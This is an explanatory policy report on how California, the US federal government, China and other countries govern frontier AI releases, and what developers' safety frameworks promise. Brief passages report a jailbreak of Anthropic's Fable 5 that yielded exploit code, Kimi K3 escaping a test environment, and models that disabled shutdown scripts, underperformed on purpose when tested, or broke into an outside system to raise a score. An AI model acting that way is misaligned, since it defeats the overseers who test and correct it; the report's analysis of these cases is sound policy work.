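The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It first did so in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose cybersecurity capability OpenAI had rated "High" under its own framework. The group argued that the framework required safeguards to prevent such a model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

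OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it and relied on indirect ones. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

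The dispute is a good test of SB 53 because it concerns what OpenAI promised, not how dangerous the model was. If the attorney general sued, a court would have to interpret a framework that OpenAI wrote for its own use. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. The statute excuses a company's misleading statements about its compliance if they were made reasonably and in good faith, but this defence doesn't cover a failure to comply.

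The Midas Project alleged a second breach in September 2026, over OpenAI's Astra models. The month before, OpenAI had announced that Astra had reached a critical threshold in the company's framework because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place. It was also rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident. When a company revises its framework while developing a model, anyone alleging a breach must first establish which version applied at the time.

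Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog's allegation has no legal effect unless the attorney general takes it up. Still, SB 53 made it possible for both accusations to be about breaking the law, whereas before 2026 the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise.

### Disclosure as a first step

Supporters of SB 53 mostly defend it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that legislators who act early may write poor rules into law, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies know most about their models, so the law leaves them to design and disclose their own methods, while public bodies verify what they say. Several contributors to the report have since joined organisations with an interest in the law.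 One author now works for the California office that receives the incident reports, another works for Anthropic, and an adviser works for OpenAI.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A law written in 2024 might well have prescribed tests that advances in models had made useless by 2026, whereas a company can revise its framework in weeks.

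The main objection to SB 53 is that developers set the standards by which the state will judge them. According to an analysis of an earlier draft for the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since they can now be sued for breaking a precise commitment and a vague one is almost impossible to break. The EU's Code of Practice also lets developers set their own limits, but they must defend them to a regulator that can order changes, a power California lacks under SB 53.

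Publication does discourage the worst of this, because a developer that weakens its framework has to explain why in public, and journalists, rivals and its own staff can compare the two versions. But this deterrent depends on outsiders understanding the documents and caring enough to object.

The "verify" half of the Carnegie formula is also weak in California. SB 53 doesn't require audits or give the Office of Emergency Services the power to test models or inspect developers. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. Illinois goes further by requiring an audit, but that requirement doesn't start until 2028.

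Disclosure is a reasonable first step as long as the law produces the evidence that later rules would need. By that test, the definition of a critical safety incident is a more urgent problem than developers' freedom to write their own frameworks. The Hugging Face break-in was among the most informative safety failures of SB 53's first year, but SB 53 was not how California learned of it. Unless officials change their reading of the definition, the state's first annual summary of critical safety incidents, due in 2027, will omit the break-in.

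## What can the US federal government do to stop a release?

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so no federal agency has a power designed to stop the release of a dangerous one. The government relies on voluntary testing, informal pressure and laws written for other purposes. In June 2026 it used an export law in a way that took two of Anthropic's models off the market worldwide for 18 days. The White House has tried to displace state laws such as SB 53. Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would let a regulator block a release, but none is law.

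### Voluntary testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests frontier models for the federal government. NIST has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to match the government's new term for AI.

CAISI has agreements with five developers. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in 2024 and later renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

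Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model can do even where the public version would refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI focuses on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

CAISI can't make a developer hand over a model, fix a flaw or delay a launch. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no example, so the 40 evaluations are better evidence that developers cooperate than that the tests change what they release. CAISI's other duties are also in slight tension with its testing role. It is the industry's main point of contact in government, and it is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

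President Trump extended the voluntary approach on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

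The order expressly bars using this section to require a licence or permit for new models. It also defines covered models only by their cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. CAISI might still test such a model under its own agreements.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. The jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

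The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor.

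At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). He gave no reasons. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that evening.

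Commerce lifted the ban in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff, and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the ban, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to public use the next day.

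Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the changes the company had made in the meantime. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, warn the government promptly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government tests.

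The letter forced Anthropic to withdraw a product and sped up a change to it. It is less clear whether the letter made anyone safer. Anthropic tried the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including some of its own much weaker ones, and all eight could produce it. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have done the same work with a model that stayed on sale.

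Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous flaw, but Commerce has not explained what an attacker could have done with this one.

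### How an export rule reached American users

US export law covers technology as well as goods, and it can apply even when nothing crosses a border. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a chip company shows controlled designs to a Canadian engineer in its Texas office, that counts as an export to Canada. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

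Commerce can immediately require a single company to get a licence by sending it a private "is informed" letter, without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national worldwide.

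The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

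The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans. The domestic release stopped only because the company couldn't separate American users from foreign ones on a Friday evening. A developer that already checked its customers' citizenship could have received the same letter and kept selling to most of the US market. The government's power to halt a release at home therefore depends partly on how AI companies sign up their users, which the companies could change.

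It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a customer who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or its source code. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department's export bureau treated remote access to software as outside export rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

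Commerce could argue that access gives away the technology indirectly, because a foreign company could use the model's answers for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed export rule even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them.

Rozenshtein raises a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. If so, the export is the model's answer, which the user clearly receives. But this argument would justify controls only on dangerous answers, while Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, even for foreigners with harmless requests. To defend such a broad ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's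 filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers.

No court has decided the question in this case. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

### OpenAI's Sol

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, and limited access to "a small group of trusted partners", which it said the government had requested. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each of the roughly 20 partners. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks and said this kind of restricted access should not become the default.

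Commerce is not known to have sent OpenAI a letter, and it may not have needed to. OpenAI was deciding how to release Sol while its main competitor's best public model was switched off. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the June order. A request backed by that threat is voluntary only in a narrow sense. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had concluded in June that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model.

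That conclusion goes a bit too far, since no rule requires a developer to ask. But a developer with a highly capable model has good reason to. The arrangement can therefore delay releases without a written standard, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill is unlikely to challenge a request in court.

### Should export controls do this job?

The best reason to use export controls is speed. If a public model really could help thousands of people attack hospitals or power companies, the damage might come within days, while writing a new regulation takes months. The voluntary scheme has no remedy when a developer refuses, which Sacks says is what happened. Anthropic improved its safeguards within three weeks of the letter, and it would probably have moved more slowly if Fable 5 had stayed on sale.

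However, nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The letter barred a Canadian hospital's security team from using Fable 5 but would have let an American criminal use it lawfully. The ban also applied to foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the flaw. If Fable 5's safeguards were too weak for the public, they were also too weak for Americans, and export law cannot address that.

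The other serious problem is that the government has published no test. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June what evidence he had relied on, whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the ban lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't need the review by other departments that licence applications receive. The Pentagon was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, so the secrecy made it easy to suspect that the government had singled the company out.

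A published test would have to specify how bad a jailbreak must be before the government steps in. Anthropic has started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if eight other models could match it. Companies would be grading flaws in their own products, but a regulator could use the same scale to do its own scoring.

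In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for remedies in proportion to the problem. For Fable 5, the government could have ordered Anthropic to block the Amazon technique within a few days, or to switch off the model's cybersecurity functions until it did. Either order would have left most customers with a working product.

Even Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it acts under a statute and the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a power days before the letter arrived. The dispute is therefore mainly about what the government should have to prove before it stops a release.

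In September the administration returned to voluntary commitments, and on the 29th Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a set of safety standards. The headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes the standards, and a company that breaks them commits no offence. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they include independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining access to places they shouldn't, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

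### The attempt to displace state law

The White House has been more consistent in opposing state regulation. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and to deny some federal broadband money to states that have them, as far as federal law allows. It told other agencies to consider similar conditions for their own grants.

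A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation. Without either, the task force has to persuade a judge that the state law is unconstitutional. A challenge based on interstate commerce looks difficult, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar one to California's rules on pork from other states. SB 53 may be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, since it compels companies to publish information about their models, and the order directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel disclosure.

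In March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would override state rules, but Congress has not enacted one. Despite the threats, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law, eight days after the December order, and Illinois passed its stricter law in July 2026.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which the AI policy publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department to evaluate models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the White House wants pre-emption. The proposals differ mainly in when the government could step in.

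Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The developer would have to wait for the regulator's decision, however long it took. The act is the closest of the three to the licensing that Trump's June order disclaimed.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on how the regulator decided what counts as dangerous. A developer could face the same uncertainty Anthropic did in June, although this time the regulator's powers would come from Congress.

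The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could find a problem well before a launch. The bill would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could affect a model before it was ready for release. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of these measures would start 18 months after the bill became law.

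The Fable 5 case suggests that approval before release would not be enough. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped examine the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and none found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of cyberattack. A regulator might well have approved the model on that evidence. It would then have needed the power to act on Amazon's report after release, and a rule for deciding whether to accept a fix or require the model's withdrawal.

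## How do China and other countries control which AI systems are released?

Unlike the EU and the United States, China makes developers pass a government check before they offer most generative AI services to the public. The check focuses on a model's output, especially about politics, and covers little of what the model can do. South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom have lighter rules that don't require approval before launch. But several governments have used privacy or communications law to restrict an AI product within days.

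### Filing before launch

China's Interim Measures of 2023 apply to generative AI services for the public in mainland China that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. They normally cover general chatbots, but they don't cover models that a company uses only internally. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs the system. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. This helps explain what the services are tested for.

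A company with its own model has to complete a "filing". The company assesses the model's safety, using its own staff or an outside assessor, and submits the results to the local cyberspace office. That office reviews the application and can try out the model before passing the application to the national regulator. If an app only calls a model that already has a filing, the company registers the app with the local office instead. A travel app that runs on DeepSeek's model would normally use this shorter process. Either way, the app must display the model's name and the filing or registration number.

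The Asia Society describes China's filing system as the country's main clearance mechanism for generative AI. An unfiled service risks removal, particularly if it has many users or produces illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). App stores also have to check compliance before listing a service. Prosecutors have charged the founder of Alien Chat, a chatbot service, over pornographic content that the service generated.

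Cui (2025) reports that 64 generative AI services in China had completed a filing by December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total reached 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 apps registered locally. The regulator cleared about 50 services a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025. The notice doesn't give the number of rejected or abandoned applications, so outsiders can't tell how often the check stops or delays a launch.

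### Thirty-one risks and a pass mark

Companies prepare for the check with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but one of its stated purposes is to support the filing system. It covers 31 types of risk in five groups.

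| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum test questions for each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
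| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | 20 |

The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 types of risk and every language the service supports. Human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and software such as a keyword filter checks the answers to another sample of at least 1,000. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes an answer.

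Two more question banks, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions the model must refuse. The other contains questions it must answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. If the company samples 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first and may refuse at most 15 from the second. The second test prevents a company from passing with a model that avoids every question about China.

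A company also can't use a source of training data if more than 5% of the content sampled from it is "illegal and unhealthy". It needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords for finding such content, and must update the list every week.

Violations are often political. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions that one of the standard's drafting organisations helped write. They test whether a model treats advocating human rights as a potential threat to state power, and academic research or public art as potential forms of "terrorism and extremism".

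For prohibited content, the Chinese standard sets a much more definite test than ISO/IEC 42001 or the draft European risk standard, which both let companies set their own limits. It also lists the people and organisations that drafted it, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, whereas outsiders can't find out who employs the experts on Europe's committee.

But each company writes its own test questions, so it could reach the pass mark by training its model on similar questions, without making the model much safer. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

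### Labels, companions and the cybersecurity law

China added several rules in 2025 and 2026, mostly about content and users. Since 1 September 2025, a mandatory standard has required labels on AI-generated content, some visible to users and others hidden in the file's metadata for platforms to detect. *China TMT*, an update on late 2025 from the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the CAC was soon pursuing cases of missing labels of both kinds.

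Rules for AI companions followed on 15 July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, providers must assess how dependent users are on the service, warn them against excessive use and intervene if they show signs of addiction or extreme emotion. Chambers adds that services with a million registered users need a security assessment. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, regulators made the final rules easier on companies than the draft by exempting tutoring bots and productivity assistants and dropping a requirement for a human to take over the conversation in situations such as suicidal thoughts, but they tightened the protection of children. Of the 133 services that completed a filing in September and October, only one was an AI companion.

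The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time but adds no new legal requirements, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* says the clause has some value because it gives later AI rules a basis in statute. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but the government has not published a draft.

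### Dangerous capabilities

None of the 31 risk types specifically concerns biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. Some questions about weapons would fall under terrorism or violence, and a model that answered too many of them would fail. But a refusal shows little about what the model could do with few safeguards, which the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to test. China's question banks also show little about what a model does when it acts as an agent. A test of 2,000 questions and answers would hardly have predicted that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, would get out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, an incident reported in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

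Chinese officials do take such dangers seriously. In 2024 a standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. It warned that a future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version also warned that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered this addition significant but was not satisfied with the proposed countermeasure, which was a stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from open-source models.

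TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, describes models that disabled shutdown scripts or deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested. It also mentions a model that broke into an outside system to improve its test score, apparently a reference to the Hugging Face incident. The framework is guidance, so a company can't be fined for ignoring it. But the legal scholar Wen Yuheng argues in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can judge companies against it when supervising them.

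Testers and developers now share some of this concern. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers of agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Chinese authorities have also begun building their own benchmark, but the concerns Chen (2026) mentions in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* are data leaks and hallucinations. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that sorts its unreleased models into three risk tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

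Sources differ on how hard it would be to add dangerous capabilities to the filing test. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that China could easily copy the EU's Code of Practice, since its regulators already enforce far more demanding rules on content. The Asia Society is less optimistic because it finds that China's technical institutes can evaluate models but lack authority, while the agencies with authority lack the expertise. Both are probably right about different parts of the problem. The CAC could use the filing process to require a test, before launch, of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but it would need someone to design the test and decide what result should stop a release.

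After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China, in its account of the meeting, called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither government published a binding text.

### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines a list of sensitive uses, like the EU's, with a compute threshold, like California's. Companies must label AI-generated content and tell users when a product uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, such as systems for hiring or loan decisions. Developers of high-impact systems must manage risks and provide human oversight. Developers of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's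 life and report the results to the science ministry.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and it applies to only a few breaches, such as failing to tell users about AI or disobeying a corrective order. The government promised a grace period of at least a year, so it won't impose the first fine before 2027. Such a small fine would hardly affect a large developer's decision to release a model, but the ministry's power to order a company to stop a violation could matter more.

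Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, requires companies to cooperate with government AI policy but sets no fines. The government can investigate when AI harms people's rights and advise the company responsible. In January 2026 it asked X, Elon Musk's social network, to stop the chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. A company that ignores such a request risks criticism and perhaps a stricter law later, which may worry a Japanese firm more than a foreign one.

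The United Kingdom chose in 2023 to rely on its existing regulators to oversee AI. The government gave them five principles, including safety and fairness, to apply within their own fields, but these create no legal duties for developers. Penalties come from laws that weren't written specifically for AI. The data protection regulator can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models but can't stop their release.

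Ofcom opened an investigation of X over Grok's images on 12 January 2026. In February it said it could not investigate xAI, Grok's developer, over images made in the separate Grok app, because the act did not cover every kind of chatbot. Whether Ofcom could investigate therefore depended on which app the user had opened, even if the same model produced the same image.

### Blocking a product under older law

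In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, and that ChatGPT had no way of checking users' ages. OpenAI cut off Italian users almost at once. It restored access four weeks later, on 28 April, after adding an age check, a clearer privacy notice and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. These changes did not affect the model's abilities.

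DeepSeek, by contrast, initially offered no changes. When the Garante asked what data its chatbot collected, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores on 29 January 2025, and the Garante ordered a block the next day, two days after announcing its questions.

DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where the privacy regulator had new downloads suspended from 15 February. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped these transfers, revised its privacy policy and returned to the app stores on 28 April. Neither country could do much about the model itself, because DeepSeek had published the weights and anyone could run the model on their own computer.

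Around the start of 2026, X users were using Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to make them appear undressed. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia, whose regulator considered the limit inadequate, did so on 11 January. On 14 January X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises.

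The two blocks probably contributed to the change, but they were not the only pressure, because Ofcom and California's attorney general had also opened investigations by 14 January. Despite the new limits, Reuters reporters found in early February that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people, even when told that those people had not consented.

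## What do developers promise in their own safety frameworks?

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by 2025. A developer can promise more in its framework than any law requires. Anthropic did so in 2023, when it promised to stop building stronger models if it could not make them safe. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with weaker ones, some of which depend on how careful its competitors are.

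### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack new models before release to find weaknesses, to protect the models' weights from theft, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. They didn't say what test result would make them hold a model back.

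METR introduced the idea of a safety framework, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a framework and to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level.

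Companies have not made a stricter joint promise since. But each signatory decides for itself which risks are intolerable, and no government can enforce the text. In February 2025, the G7 countries added a reporting scheme in which developers answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risk and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but participation is voluntary and there is no penalty for vague answers.

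### From a named danger to a release decision

Developers promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, they will have certain safeguards in place before they go further. This means they first have to name the danger and set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the safeguards become necessary.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-funded team that would otherwise need to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists could use the model instead.

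Some thresholds are much harder to define. Anthropic has one for models that automate AI research, because such models could bring every other danger closer. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Anthropic gives an example in which more compute and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain over a year:

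- normal progress: 3 × 3 = 9 times in a year
- doubled progress: 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it specified that the doubling test isn't met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without them.

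The developer then tests the model. Because the developer can't let a novice build a real weapon, it uses substitute tests, such as checking whether volunteers with the model plan the steps better than volunteers with only a search engine. Results near a threshold are often inconclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Treating a threshold as crossed when tests can't rule it out is a sensible precaution, but it depends heavily on the judgment of the people who interpret the tests.

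The next step is to apply safeguards. At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users such as vetted researchers, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls against theft of the weights. Finally, the people in charge decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that has crossed a threshold can still go on sale if they accept the case for its safeguards.

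### Thresholds, decision-makers and the right to change the text

The three best-known frameworks differ in what they cover and who makes the decisions. The table describes version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, because OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since the Hugging Face break-in.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
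|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; misalignment and AI research |
| Safeguards | Keeps its present protections against weapons; sets public goals for more advanced models | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", during development too | Security levels for the weights, and limits on what users can get from the model |
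| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; the board can overrule it | An internal body that reviews a safety case |
| Who changes the text | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leadership, advised by the same safety group | The company |

Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a model that could break into well-defended networks would cross a threshold at OpenAI but not necessarily at Anthropic. Anthropic does take the danger seriously, since it gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners. But it made that decision case by case, and this policy contains no promise about cyberattacks that outsiders could hold it to.

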